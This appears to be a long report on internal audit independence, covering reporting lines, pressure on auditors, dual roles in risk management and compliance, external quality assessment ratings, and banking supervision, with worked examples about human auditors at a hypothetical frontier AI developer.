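However, auditors recommended the investment more favourably to the audit committee than to management, even though the committee was the one with doubts. Hoos and colleagues had not expected this result. It suggests that an auditor might list the risks frankly for the committee but still endorse the project, so that a busy director who read only the recommendation would get a more favourable view than management did.

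The sample was small. If the four versions of the case went to groups of similar size, about 20 people read each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the reporting line when internal audit was not used as a training ground. The auditors were also giving advice, which leaves more room for judgement than checking whether a payment had two approvals.

Giving directors power over promotions can make internal auditors less objective. In a 2013 experiment summarised by Hoos and colleagues, Rose, Rose and Norman varied whether internal audit was a training ground for management and how much control the board had over auditors' promotion to senior management. Auditors who expected to move into management were less objective, and giving the audit committee more power also reduced objectivity. Moving power from executives to directors may therefore not free auditors,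 because those who want a promotion that directors control have a reason to please them too.

Not all studies find that training grounds do harm. In *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, Chacko (2020) recruited experienced internal auditors in the United States and India for an experiment on fraud and control risk. Participants read about either career auditors or auditors on their way to management, who in both cases reported to either the audit committee chair or the chief financial officer. Chacko expected career auditors to be more conservative, particularly those who reported to the committee chair, but the type of auditor made no significant difference, either alone or in combination with the reporting line. One explanation for the differing results is that auditors will slant an opinion about an investment, where reasonable people differ,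 more readily than a rating of fraud.

Auditors may also find it harder to call some problems serious. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency (2018)* reports an experiment in which internal auditors were less likely to find a material weakness, a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts, when the problem was the "tone at the top" than when it lay in a specific process. A chief executive who ignores the expense rules can do more damage than a missing signature on an invoice, because other people copy him, but the missing signature is much easier to prove. The reporting line to the board exists largely so that auditors can report problems at the top, so it matters if they underrate those problems.

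### Evidence from company accounts

Other researchers study real companies to see whether better internal audit goes with better accounts. They often measure the quality of the accounts by looking at abnormal accruals. If a company sells $10 million of goods on credit in December, it records the revenue before any cash arrives, an adjustment accountants call an accrual. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be, given its sales, equipment and other factors, and treat any large unexplained remainder as a possible sign that managers have manipulated profits.

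*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) presents evidence that internal audit monitors financial reporting effectively only when it is both competent and independent. A skilled auditor who answers only to the chief financial officer may discover that the December sales were fictitious and then have to drop the matter. An independent auditor who doesn't understand revenue accounting is free to report such sales to the board but won't detect them. This might also explain some of the mixed results on reporting lines. If a better reporting line helps only competent teams, a study that doesn't separate them from weaker teams could find little effect.

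*CEO involvement in selecting CAE, internal audit competency and independence* reports that financial reporting quality was high only at companies where the chief executive took no part in choosing the chief audit executive, and recommends that chief executives stay out of the choice. That would be stricter than the Standards, under which the board authorises the appointment but senior management is invited to give input.

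Results of this kind can be fragile. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, which uses data from Malaysia, first found that companies with better internal audit had more abnormal accruals, when one would hope for fewer. The relationship reversed once the researchers excluded companies that outsourced internal audit or had political connections. There may be good reasons to treat those companies separately, since political ties could weaken any auditor, but a finding that changes direction when some companies are excluded is a weak basis for a global rule.

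The larger difficulty is that companies choose their own reporting lines. A diligent board will probably give the chief audit executive direct access, but it will also hire careful accountants, question optimistic forecasts and dismiss a dishonest finance chief. Its accounts might be just as good if internal audit reported to someone else. Researchers can adjust for a company's size and industry, but a board's diligence is hard to measure. The bias can also run the other way. A company that has just had an accounting scandal may move internal audit under the audit committee, and a study could then associate that reporting line with bad accounts.

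The Internal Audit Foundation's budget figures don't show that reporting to the chief executive protects internal audit's budget. In 2025 only 9% of internal audit functions in financial services had their budgets cut, compared with more than 20% at listed companies outside finance, and chief audit executives at financial firms are about five times as likely to report administratively to the chief executive. But 60% in the public sector report to a chief executive or political body, and 20% of those functions had cuts too. The functional line can't explain the gap either, because it runs to the board at 95% of both the financial firms and the other listed companies. Financial firms may have had fewer cuts because financial supervisors take an interest in internal audit, or simply because the firms had a better year.

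A more convincing test would need a rule that forced some companies to move internal audit's reporting line while similar companies kept theirs. Researchers could then compare how the two groups' audit plans, findings and accounts changed. It would still be hard to isolate the rule's effect, since it would probably arrive with other reforms.

### Pressure to change findings

Surveys of auditors leave little doubt that managers interfere. Larry Rittenberg, a professor emeritus at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte & Touche, studied political pressure on internal auditors for the IIA's research foundation. They surveyed North American chief audit executives and held interviews and focus groups, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. The Journal of Accountancy reports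 a survey sample of 494.

Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the main results:

- 54.7% had at least once received an order to omit or modify an important finding
- 49.0% had received an order not to do audit work in a high-risk area
- 31.5% had received an order to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone

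The 49% figure may be the most important. A suppressed finding at least leaves working papers and an auditor who remembers it, but an audit that never happens leaves neither, and a board that reads the year's reports will see no sign of it. Experiments on risk ratings can't detect this problem because they start by giving the auditor a case.

The IIA's 2015 survey found lower figures. Of the 10,055 internal auditors who answered the question, 23% said they had been told to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding at some point in their careers, 65% said they never had, and 11% preferred not to answer. Even among chief audit executives, who reported more pressure than their staff, the share was 29%, about half of what Rittenberg and Miller found. The IIA presents its survey as corroborating Rittenberg and Miller, which overstates how closely the results agree.

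Differences in method probably account for part of the gap. The IIA surveyed auditors around the world and asked only about significant changes to valid findings. Auditors who had been pressured may also have been more likely to respond to a survey about it. Both surveys rely on the auditor's own account, and a manager who thought he was correcting a mistake might remember the same conversation differently.

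Refusals to answer are hard to interpret. In East Asia and the Pacific, 15% reported pressure, the lowest share of any region, but 19% declined to answer. The IIA's author suspects that many of those who declined had felt pressure to keep quiet. If everyone who declined worldwide had been pressured, the share would be 34% instead of 23%. That is an upper limit, since some people just dislike such questions.

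The IIA also asked where the pressure came from, and 44% of staff auditors and 34% of directors and managers named the internal audit department itself as the primary source. Some of this may be ordinary supervision. The author suggests that inexperienced auditors raise trivial points or explain them badly, and a competent manager should remove those. But a chief audit executive who wants to avoid conflict can remove serious findings in the same way, and her reporting line to the board doesn't help the junior auditor who wrote them. According to *'Serving Two Masters' and the Chief Audit Executive's Communication* (2013), the tone set by the chief audit executive is critical when management and the audit committee have competing priorities.

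Managers can also influence internal audit without giving orders. Accounting Today mentions threats of dismissal and even physical threats, but also quieter methods such as cutting the audit team's staff and budget. A chief audit executive might even soften a finding without any pressure from a manager. Suppose she knows that the chief financial officer will write her performance review in December, and in October she describes a failed control in his department as "an opportunity for improvement". She may not notice that she has softened the finding, and she could truthfully say in both surveys that nobody had ever directed her to change one.

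### How far does the evidence support the rule?

The evidence does not establish that auditors become franker when they report to an audit committee, so it does not support defending the rule on that ground. The experiments disagree, and Norman and colleagues' result suggests that auditors become less frank.

The better argument for the rule is that it limits what managers can do to auditors. A chief financial officer who can cancel an audit, cut the audit budget or dismiss the chief audit executive without asking the board doesn't need to worry about candid audit ratings. None of the experiments tested this protection, since no participant could lose a job or have an audit cancelled. The pressure surveys show that the danger is real, but not how much reporting to the board reduces it. For now, this argument rests mostly on reasoning, which is strong.

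The research is more useful as a guide to what a board should do once internal audit reports to it. If auditors are afraid to bring a high risk rating to the committee, directors can reduce that fear by meeting them regularly and not punishing honest warnings that turn out to be wrong. Directors can also read the risk ratings as well as the recommendations, and find out which auditors hope to become managers. They should also make sure the audit team is competent enough to find problems worth reporting.

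Directors could also ask the chief audit executive each year for a list of the audits she considered but did not do, naming anyone who objected to each. The list would take her perhaps an hour to write, and it would address the interference a board is least likely to notice on its own.

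## What if the head of internal audit also runs compliance or risk management?

A reporting line to the board protects internal audit from managers, but it helps much less when the chief audit executive is also a manager. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey of late 2025, 86% of chief audit executives were responsible for at least one area outside internal audit. About a third (34%) were responsible for enterprise risk management, the company-wide process for identifying and managing risks, and 27% for compliance.

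Some nonaudit roles are close to auditing. The most common is fraud investigation (47%), where the chief audit executive still examines what other people did. Compliance and risk management involve decisions about how the company operates, and a chief audit executive who makes those decisions and later audits them is reviewing her own work.

Suppose a retailer's chief audit executive builds its privacy programme and leaves one customer database off the list of systems to protect. When she audits the programme a year later, she checks every database on the list and finds them all in order. She is honest, but she believes the list is complete because she wrote it. If she did notice the gap, she would have to report her own mistake to the board. The board also has one fewer source of information, because the same person now writes both the compliance report and the audit report.

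### Why companies combine the jobs

The IIA gives three examples of how this happens. A new regulation may require controls immediately, the chief audit executive may be the best person to adapt risk management to a new market, or the organisation may be too small to afford a separate compliance function.

The Internal Audit Foundation's figures by sector suggest that small size can't be the whole explanation. As before, the figures for the other sectors exclude financial firms.

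| Sector | Responsible for enterprise risk management | Responsible for compliance | No area outside internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 24% | 20% | 26% |
| Publicly traded | 47% | 30% | 7% |
| Privately held | 48% | 10% | 14% |
| Nonprofit | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| Public sector | 26% | 37% | 13% |
| All | 34% | 27% | 14% |

Nearly half of chief audit executives at listed companies are also responsible for risk management, though most of these companies could presumably pay for a separate risk manager. The share is about half as large at financial firms, where supervisors have their own rules on separating the roles.

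The Internal Audit Foundation's *Collaboration Without Compromise* describes steady growth in this kind of work, but the practice is not new. *Internal Audit Involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (de Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam, 2011) cites a 2005 survey, mostly of North Americans, in which internal audit was primarily responsible for enterprise risk management at 36% of organisations. The two surveys used different questions, so the similar figures don't disprove the growth, but they do make it look smaller.

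### What Standard 7.1 requires

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *International Standards for the Professional Practice of Internal Auditing* (2016) introduced a separate standard, effective January 2017, that required safeguards whenever the chief audit executive had, or expected to have, responsibilities outside internal auditing. Under the Institute's 2024 Standards, the chief audit executive must discuss any such role with the board and senior management and advise them on safeguards. It is also an essential condition that the board acknowledge the threat to independence when it approves the role. Under the Institute's older practice guide, *Internal Audit and the Second Line of Defense*, the chief audit executive had to confirm that management accepted this risk. Asking the board makes more sense, because the board loses an independent opinion.

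The remaining requirements depend on how long the role lasts. For an ongoing role, the charter must record the responsibilities, the nature of the work and the safeguards. If internal audit would normally audit the area, the company must obtain assurance some other way. The IIA's example is a competent outside provider who reports independently to the board.

If the chief audit executive runs the other area only temporarily, an independent third party must provide assurance on that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterward. The chief audit executive must also have a plan to transfer the responsibilities to management.

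The wording is oddly stricter for temporary roles than for ongoing ones. An independent third party must provide assurance over a temporary role, while an ongoing role requires only "alternative processes", such as using an outside provider. The accompanying advice blurs the rule for temporary roles by describing the third party as overseeing the assurance work rather than providing it. On that looser reading, internal auditors could still test their boss's work under an outsider's supervision, so a board should prefer the stricter reading.

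The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Risk management and internal audit* suggests further safeguards for companies with a joint head of audit and risk. The joint head could have a deputy for internal audit who gives an objective audit view of risk. The audit committee should know about the conflicting loyalties and may want an outsider to check internal audit's view from time to time. The institute also warns that combined jobs further down the team make it even harder to tell the two kinds of work apart. Having a deputy is useful, but the deputy would still be assessing their own boss's decisions, so they should be able to meet the committee without the joint head.

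### Does running risk management make auditors less willing to report failures?

De Zwaan and colleagues tested this with 117 certified internal auditors in Australia. They read about Tim, the chief internal auditor of a fictional construction company. Tim's staff discover a serious breakdown in the risk procedures for contract specifications. Company policy requires him to write a special report for the audit committee, but he could quietly fix the procedures instead.

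In some versions of the case, Tim had only reviewed the company's risk management and other people had made the decisions. In others he had led much of the work, told the risk officer which procedures to adopt and insisted on several cheaper ones. The participants rated how likely he was to report the breakdown, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 9 (highly likely). The average was 7.19 when Tim had only reviewed risk management and 5.17 when he had helped to run it.

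The researchers also varied the audit committee. The stronger committee had only independent directors, met at least six times a year and held private meetings with Tim. The weaker one met twice a year and had never met him privately. The committee's strength made no significant difference. Where Tim had helped to run risk management, the average was 5.32 with the stronger committee and 5.06 with the weaker one.

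This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a good relationship with the board will make up for a conflicting role. De Zwaan and colleagues acknowledge, but think it unlikely, that two effects could have cancelled out: Tim might trust a strong committee more but also expect it to be less forgiving of his mistakes. The participants also doubted that either committee would detect the breakdown if Tim kept quiet, with average ratings of 3.83 and 3.32 out of 9.

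The gap of about two points may show how reluctant people are to report their own bad decisions, because Tim had worked in risk management and had also pushed for cheaper procedures in the system that failed. It doesn't show that an auditor who runs a few risk workshops becomes less candid. The participants were also predicting what Tim would do. Asking for predictions may encourage honest answers on a sensitive subject, but it doesn't measure how anyone actually behaves.

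Later research hasn't filled the gap. *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships* (Nkansa, Barr-Pulliam and Walker, 2025) reviewed 77 studies of internal audit's role in risk management, published from 2004 to 2024. Only 15 concerned roles that auditors should not take on, and none of those used archival data, such as company records. Some of the 15 covered related subjects, such as using internal audit to train managers, so even fewer addressed combined roles.

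In a newer experiment, 188 practising internal auditors thought management was least likely to manipulate earnings when the internal audit function kept its assurance work separate from its advisory work and also used continuous auditing, which checks transactions as they occur. This gives some support for dividing the work between different people, but the experiment measured what auditors expected managers to do, not what managers did.

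Auditors seem fairly relaxed about these dual roles. CPA Practice Advisor reports research in which 80% of respondents said they had no responsibilities shared between the second and third lines that put internal audit's independence at risk. This is only partly reassuring, because auditors who judge whether a second role compromises their independence are again reviewing their own work.

### Is it ever a good idea?

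One reason to combine the roles is that internal auditors and risk managers share many skills, and auditors already know the company's processes and controls, as Nkansa and colleagues note. A company with 80 employees may have only one person who understands both its controls and the law. Hiring a second would be expensive and might take six months.

The Internal Audit Foundation observes that a nonaudit role can also give the chief audit executive more influence. If she runs risk management, executives will probably invite her to the meeting where they decide whether to launch a product.

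However, she can get much of this benefit without making management's decisions. In 2004 the IIA sorted internal audit's roles in risk management into three groups, which de Zwaan and colleagues list. Giving assurance on risk management is core audit work. With safeguards, auditors may also coach managers, help them identify risks and coordinate the process. They should not decide how much risk the company will take, choose its responses to risks or be accountable for risk management. A chief audit executive who sits in the launch meeting as an adviser would hear the same discussion and could still audit the launch if someone else made the decision.

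Combining the roles also saves less money than it seems to. Suppose a company avoids paying a compliance manager $200,000 a year by giving the job to its chief audit executive. If it then pays an outside firm $80,000 a year to audit compliance, it saves $120,000, and its chief audit executive has less time for auditing. A cheaper outside review would save more but would be a weaker safeguard.

Combining the roles is reasonable at a very small company, or for a few months in an emergency. It is hard to justify as a permanent arrangement at a company that can afford two people.

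### An example: nine months in charge of a safety framework

Suppose a frontier AI developer has a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards a model needs before release. The manager of the framework's compliance programme resigns in December 2026. The chief audit executive audited the programme last year and knows it better than anyone else available. With the board's approval, she runs it from 1 January to 30 September 2027, when a new manager takes over.

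| Period | Who runs the programme | Who may give the board assurance on it |
|---|---|---|
| Until 31 December 2026 | The original manager | Internal audit |
| 1 January to 30 September 2027 | The chief audit executive | An independent third party |
| 1 October 2027 to 30 September 2028 | The new manager | An independent third party |
| From 1 October 2028 | The new manager | Internal audit, if 12 months was long enough |

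In June 2027 the company prepares to release a model, and the chief audit executive certifies that staff ran all the required tests. If the audit committee wants assurance on this, her deputy can't provide it, even if she stays out of his work. The IIA's examples of impairment include assurance work by the internal audit function in any area its head is responsible for. The committee needs an outsider, and should choose one itself. It should also ask the outsider to follow up the findings from last year's audit, because the chief audit executive is now responsible for fixing problems that she reported.

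Her team can still audit payroll or the purchase of computer chips, but it is less clear whether it can audit security. If the framework requires certain protections against theft of the model and her programme checks them, the outsider should cover those protections too.

Nine months in the role therefore leads to 21 months of outside assurance. If the new manager arrives two months late, the 12 months also start two months late. The impairment also continues if she still has significant influence over the programme after the handover, for example if the new manager asks her in November whether he can skip a test and does what she says.

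The 12 months run from the end of her role, whatever the date of the work under audit. In October 2028, internal audit could therefore pick the June 2027 release for its sample and assess its own head's certification. The IIA advises the chief audit executive to discuss with the board and senior management whether 12 months is appropriate. The committee could let internal audit examine releases from October 2027 onwards and keep the outsider for earlier ones. It might also keep the outsider for any testing procedures she wrote that the company still uses.

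If the arrangement works well and the company makes it permanent, she no longer needs a plan to hand the programme over. The charter must describe the role and its safeguards, and the company must get assurance on the programme from another source while she runs it. The charter should specify an outside provider who reports to the board, since the Standards would allow a weaker arrangement. The IIA also suggests, as evidence of conformance, that the charter state how long the role is expected to last and how the company will periodically check that the safeguards work. If she gives up the programme in 2032, the 12-month rule for temporary roles doesn't literally apply. The general rule on auditors' previous responsibilities would still bar her from auditing the programme for a year, and the board would be wise to keep her team from auditing it too.

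### Auditors recruited from the safety team

An AI developer's internal audit function needs people who know how to test models, and many of the best candidates will already work on the company's safety team. Suppose an engineer who designed the company's tests for dangerous biological knowledge joins internal audit on 1 April 2027. Under the rule on previous responsibilities, she can't give assurance on those tests until April 2028 at the earliest.

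Only she has the conflict, so her new colleagues can audit the tests without her. They could interview her about how the tests work, as they would anyone else who had been involved. She could audit areas she was never responsible for, such as who has access to the data centres. She could also advise her old team on new tests if she first disclosed the possible impairment to whoever asked for the advice.

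This works only if internal audit has enough other people with the right skills. If a team of five includes three former safety engineers, the other two may not know enough to audit the tests. If an impairment is unavoidable, the IIA's options include postponing the audit, changing its scope, and outsourcing the work or its supervision. Outsourcing is the best of these for safety tests, since a postponed audit may come after the model's release and a narrower one may leave out the tests that matter most. If the chief audit executive is a former head of safety, an outsider should at least supervise the audit, because supervisors should also be independent of the activity under review.

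The 12-month rule covers past responsibilities, but not loyalty to former colleagues or the hope of working with them again. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* describes programmes that moved finance employees into the chief audit executive's post for three to five years and then back to finance. After the first year, these employees could audit finance without breaking the rule, even though they knew they would return to work there.

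A safety engineer on a two-year secondment to internal audit would be in the same position. The experiments on using internal audit as a training ground for managers, including the one by Hoos and colleagues, gave mixed results, so it is unclear how much her career prospects would affect an audit of safety tests. A company could avoid most of the problem by making the move to internal audit permanent, or by keeping secondees off audits of the team they will rejoin.

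## Can an outside assessment show that internal audit is independent?

A company can write every safeguard in the Standards into its charter and then ignore most of them. The profession's main check on this is the external quality assessment, in which qualified outsiders review an internal audit function and rate how far it conforms with the Standards. A careful assessment can show that the reporting lines exist and that the board uses them, but it is much less likely to detect an executive who pressures auditors in private. A function can also get a good overall rating even if it falls short on independence.

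### Internal and external assessments

Every internal audit function must also assess itself. Standard 12.1, which the IIA summarises in *Quality Assurance and Improvement Program (QAIP)*, requires the chief audit executive to monitor conformance continuously and to arrange periodic self-assessments. Other people in the organisation may do these if they know enough about internal auditing. If a self-assessment reveals a problem, the chief audit executive must write an action plan with a proposed timeline. Under Standard 8.3, she reports the results to the board and senior management at least once a year.

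Standard 8.4 requires an external assessment at least once every five years. This can be a full assessment, which outsiders carry out themselves, or a self-assessment with independent validation, in which the internal auditors assess their own function and an outsider checks their conclusions. The IIA's *Quality Services Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same two forms for the earlier Standards. The second form is weaker evidence of independence because the outsider starts from the auditors' own account, and the auditors may not think to mention, for example, that they have always cleared their drafts with the chief financial officer.

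At least one assessor must be a Certified Internal Auditor. According to a 2025 factsheet from IIA-Australia, assessors can't come from another department of the same organisation or from its parent company. Two organisations can't assess each other, since each would have a reason to be lenient, but three or more may take turns. An assessor's independence is also in doubt if they used to work for the company, audit its accounts or advise it on risk management.

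The essential conditions describe the board's part in the assessment. *Scaling Guidelines, based on GIAS* (IIA Netherlands, 2024), a rating guide that Dutch assessors must use, includes them in full. The board approves the plan for the assessment, including the assessor's competence and independence and any reason for choosing a self-assessment. It then requires the assessor to send it the complete results directly, so nobody at the company can edit them first. If an audit committee says it has no interest in the report, Dutch assessors must confirm this with its chair and record it as a finding.

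### How an assessor can test independence

An assessor would normally start with the charter, which sets out the reporting lines, and then look for signs that people follow it. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells audit software, includes board and audit committee agendas, minutes and the chief audit executive's presentations among the evidence of conformance. The dates in these papers can show that the board only approved a decision someone else had already made. This would be the case if the charter says the board authorises the chief audit executive's removal, but the last one left two weeks before the board discussed it.

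Minutes are less helpful on private meetings, because they may record only that a closed session took place. The assessor should ask the chief audit executive and the committee chair separately how long these sessions last and what they have led to. She can also compare the budget internal audit requested, the budget the board approved and what the function spent over several years. If spending fell short of the approved budget, there may have been a hiring freeze that the board never heard about.

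Interviews are most useful for detecting pressure that leaves no record. Under the Dutch guide, a function fails the standard on honesty and courage if its auditors don't feel supported in reporting well-founded results. An assessor can hardly find this out without talking to junior auditors in private. She should also try to speak to auditors who have left, especially the previous chief audit executive, since they risk less by speaking openly.

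The assessor can detect altered findings by comparing draft reports with final ones and asking about each important change, but she will read only a sample. IIA Netherlands bases its scoring of audit work on four files, although assessors may need more for a representative sample. Suppose an internal audit function issues 20 reports a year and executives have had serious findings removed from two of them. A random sample of four reports has a 37% chance of including at least one of the two, and the assessor would still have to notice the change.

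If an executive blocked an audit, there is no audit file for the assessor to review. The best evidence would be an early draft of the audit plan that includes a topic missing from the approved version. The assessor could then ask who wanted the topic removed. But an auditor who expected an objection to a topic may never have proposed it, so it would not appear in any draft.

### How the ratings work

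The IIA's current assessment manual has a four-point scale. The Dutch guide uses the same scale and defines the ratings as follows.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Full conformance | Everything is in order |
| General conformance | There are gaps, but the function achieves the aim of the standard |
| Partial conformance | The function does not achieve the aim, but the corrections needed are fairly small |
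| Nonconformance | The function does not achieve the aim, and the corrections needed are significant |

Assessors rate each requirement, then combine those ratings into one for each standard, one for each of the 15 principles, and one for the internal audit function as a whole. For the principles and the overall result, they use the term "achievement" instead of "conformance".

The previous scale had three points, with general conformance at the top. According to *Factsheet Quality Pre Assessment 2026* (2026), a function could get that rating with only partial conformance on some standards, whereas full achievement now requires full conformance with all of them. Old and new ratings are therefore easy to confuse. For example, International Accounting Bulletin's *Azets Risk Assurance team secures External Quality Assessment rating* reports that a provider of internal audit services received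 the "top rating" of "Generally Conforms", which would be the second-best rating today.

Standard 7.1 is the main standard on independence. The Dutch guide lists 21 items for it and treats seven as critical. These include the direct reporting relationship with the board, the chief audit executive's seniority and the annual confirmation of independence. The items it does not treat as critical under this standard include the board's authority over the chief audit executive's appointment and removal, private meetings, and the board's work to keep internal audit free from interference. This is a strange choice, because these protections matter most in a dispute with management.

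A chief audit executive might speak to the audit committee often, but always with the chief executive in the room. The committee might also have authorised her appointment but learned of her predecessor's dismissal only afterwards. An assessor could then rate two items as partial conformance: the one on private meetings and the one on appointment and removal. Neither item is critical, and the guide allows two such ratings, so the function would still generally conform with the standard on organizational independence. If the assessor rated one of these items as nonconformance, the result would be unclear, because the guide's rule for general conformance seems to allow this, but its rule for partial conformance says that a single nonconformance on a noncritical item lowers the rating to partial conformance.

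An internal audit function can fall short on independence and still get a good overall result. Under the Dutch rules, a function can receive an overall rating of general achievement with one of the first 12 principles only partially achieved, and that one can be Principle 7, "Positioned Independently". Dutch assessors must use their judgement in reaching the overall conclusion, and may depart from the formula if they explain why to their supervisory authority. Assessors in other countries may combine ratings differently, but the IIA has said that a low rating on one standard need not lower the overall conclusion. A board or an outside reader should therefore ask for the rating on Principle 7 as well as the overall one.

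Guidance also differs on what the assessor is judging. In the Dutch guide, general conformance depends on whether the function achieves the intent of the standard. In CLA's *The Global Internal Audit Standards*, guidance from an accounting firm, it depends on whether the function showed an intent to conform when limited resources made full conformance difficult. A chief audit executive who has asked for private meetings five times and always been refused has shown an intent to conform, but she still has no private meetings. The Dutch reading is better for assessing independence, because an auditor's intent to conform doesn't protect her.

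Under the Dutch guide, directors who refuse to establish a direct reporting relationship with internal audit will lower the function's rating, while the chief audit executive's own record of the refusal may have no consequence. The guide scores the essential conditions alongside the requirements, and four of the seven critical items under Standard 7.1 are conditions for the board or senior management.

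### How many functions conform?

In a survey for the Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Benchmarking* (2024), 74.9% of 216 participants in the UK and Ireland said their function conformed with more than 90% of the 2017 Standards. Another 12.1% reported partial conformance, 5.6% reported low conformance and the rest preferred not to answer. The share reporting more than 90% conformance was 58% in organisations with 1,000 employees or fewer and 81% in larger ones.

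These are the participants' own estimates, not assessors' ratings. Only 37% of participants were chief audit executives, and the Chartered IIA warns that the sample is small. A function could also conform with more than 90% of the Standards and still fail the one on independence. Participants were less confident about the 2024 Standards, and 60% said they already conformed or were on track to conform by the date the Standards took effect.

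It would be hard to tell from ratings alone whether assessments improve internal audit because, as with reporting lines, a diligent board could account for both the assessment and the good auditing. A more useful test would follow the same audit functions over time and check whether they fixed the weaknesses that assessors found.

### Who chooses the assessor?

Standard 8.4 assumes that the chief audit executive, whose own work is under assessment, selects the assessor and that the board approves the plan. The assessor may hope to be hired again in five years or to sell other services in the meantime. She also has to judge the board, since a finding that directors never meet the chief audit executive in private is a criticism of the directors who approved the assessment.

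The professional institutes also have commercial interests. IIA-Australia tells assessors not to let their employer's commercial interests influence them, and offers its own assessments in the same factsheet. The IIA writes the Standards, sells assessments against them and offers certification to functions that reach full achievement. *External Quality Assessment Successful Practices and Enhancement Observations (Through June 2025)* (Kahl, 2025) summarises the findings of the IIA's assessment service and closes by inviting readers to make the service their "strategic advisor". An assessor who has advised a function on its methods may later have to rate those methods.

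This doesn't show that any particular rating is too generous. The IIA would damage its reputation by certifying weak functions, and it excludes self-assessments with independent validation from its certification. By March 2026 it had not named any organisation on its public honor roll, though the certification was new. Kahl also repeats the IIA's preference for an administrative reporting line to the chief executive, which many clients may not welcome.

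A public body could choose or carry out the assessment instead. Banking supervisors review internal audit themselves, and inspectors general in the United States undergo peer review. PEMPAL, a network of public finance officials in Europe and Central Asia, describes a model under the earlier Standards in which a central government unit assesses the internal audit units. The central unit would not need to win the next contract. However, IIA-Australia's list of unsuitable assessors includes related bodies that regularly oversee the organisation, so a central unit with that role might not qualify under the current Standards.

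The simplest improvement at a private company is for the audit committee to select the assessor itself. It could also agree the fee, bar the assessor from selling other services to the company for a few years, and choose a different firm for the next assessment.

A frontier AI developer may have difficulty finding a suitable firm. The IIA and ECIIA's *How to Implement the Global Internal Audit Standards in the Public Sector* (2025) warns that some public sectors may not have enough qualified assessors, partly because of the certification rule. An AI developer needs a certified internal auditor and someone who can judge whether its audit staff understand model testing. Three developers could legitimately take turns assessing one another, but each might refuse to show a competitor its most important audit files.

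### What happens between assessments?

An assessment done every five years may cover only a small part of that period. IIA Netherlands tells assessors to judge the current situation, not the function's performance over the past five years. The audit files they read go back between six months and about a year and a half. This makes sense if the purpose is to help the function improve, which is the reason the guide gives. But if assessors come every five years and look back 18 months, they leave three and a half years of files unread and are unlikely to discover that an executive suppressed a finding early in that period.

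Conditions can also change soon after a good rating. According to the Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More With Less* (2026), the share of internal audit functions reporting budget cuts rose from 11% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. A function that lost a third of its budget in 2025 could keep citing a favourable 2024 assessment until 2029.

The annual self-assessment and annual confirmation of independence partly fill this gap, but both come from the chief audit executive. Five years is the maximum interval between external assessments, so a board can order one sooner. Doing so would be sensible when the chief audit executive leaves unexpectedly or the reporting line changes.

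### What could an AI developer publish?

Under the Standards, the assessment results go to the board, and a private company can withhold them from everyone else. If a frontier AI developer wants outsiders to believe that its internal audit is independent, it has to publish enough for them to check the claim.

| What to publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| The internal audit charter, including earlier versions | What authority the board has granted, and whether it has since reduced it |
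| Both reporting lines, by job title | Whether the chief audit executive's superior runs an area under audit, such as security |
| The assessor's name, who made the selection, and any other work for the company | Whether the assessor has a conflict of interest |
| The form and date of the assessment, the period it covered and the date of the next one | How much the assessor examined, and whether the result is out of date |
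| The overall rating, the ratings for each principle and for Standard 7.1, and the manual used | Whether a good overall rating conceals a weak one on independence |
| Unresolved impairments, with a deadline for fixing each | Whether the company does what it promised |

For example, if a developer said only that its internal audit function is independent and follows global standards, outsiders would have little to check. The developer could instead report that an outside firm, chosen by the audit committee, completed a full assessment in March 2028 and rated Principle 7 as partially achieved, because the chief audit executive was too junior to take a dispute to the chief executive. If the developer also promised to make the position more senior by September, a journalist could ask in October whether it had.

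Some details behind a rating may have to stay secret. An assessor might mention an unfixed weakness in the systems that protect a model from theft, and publishing it would help thieves. But the company could still disclose that managers withheld security records from internal audit for seven weeks, without revealing their contents.

The rating definitions also need to be public. The IIA charges $280 to members and $350 to others for the electronic version of its *Quality Assessment Manual, 2024 Edition* (2024), so most readers of a published rating won't have the manual it is based on. A developer could solve this by explaining each rating in a sentence or two and publishing the rules the assessor used to combine the ratings.

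Publication might make the assessment less candid. Internal auditors may be more guarded in interviews if they expect their complaints to appear in the press, and a developer that must publish its rating has more reason to look for a lenient assessor. The developer can reduce the first problem by keeping interview notes private, and the second by letting the audit committee choose the assessor.

Before the assessment begins, the developer should also commit to publishing the result. If developers published only the ratings they liked, outsiders could not tell whether a developer that published nothing had done badly or had never been assessed.

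## What do banking supervisors require beyond the Standards?

Banking supervisors, the public authorities that check whether banks are sound, examine internal audit as part of their regular work, so a bank's internal audit function does not go five years without outside review. They can make a board fix any problems with the function. They also require more than the IIA does. In the United States, for example, they expect the audit committee to approve the chief audit executive's pay, and in the United Kingdom a regulator must approve the chief audit executive before she starts the job.

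### Why supervisors care

Supervisors can't check every loan, so they use internal audit's work in place of some of their own. The Federal Reserve's *Supplemental Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* (SR 13-1, 2013) sets out how this works at larger US institutions. If Federal Reserve examiners judge internal audit effective, and it has recently covered an area they planned to test, they may reduce or drop their own testing. In high-risk areas, they consider whether to do more work anyway.

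Supervisors have their own reason to care whom internal audit reports to, because they may rely on its findings. For example, examiners who planned to check 300 mortgage files might check only 50 if internal audit had already checked a similar sample and found errors in 2% of the files. But if a manager had persuaded the auditors to leave out the worst branch, and the true error rate was 9%, the supervisor would be relying on the same wrong number as the board.

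Supervisors can also make a board act, which the IIA cannot. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), the supervisor reports any weakness in internal audit to the board and requires remedial action. If the function is inadequate, the board must write a plan to fix it, and the supervisor can demand changes and monitor progress. The Federal Reserve generally treats a function that does not follow its guidance as ineffective, and its examiners then stop relying on the auditors' work.

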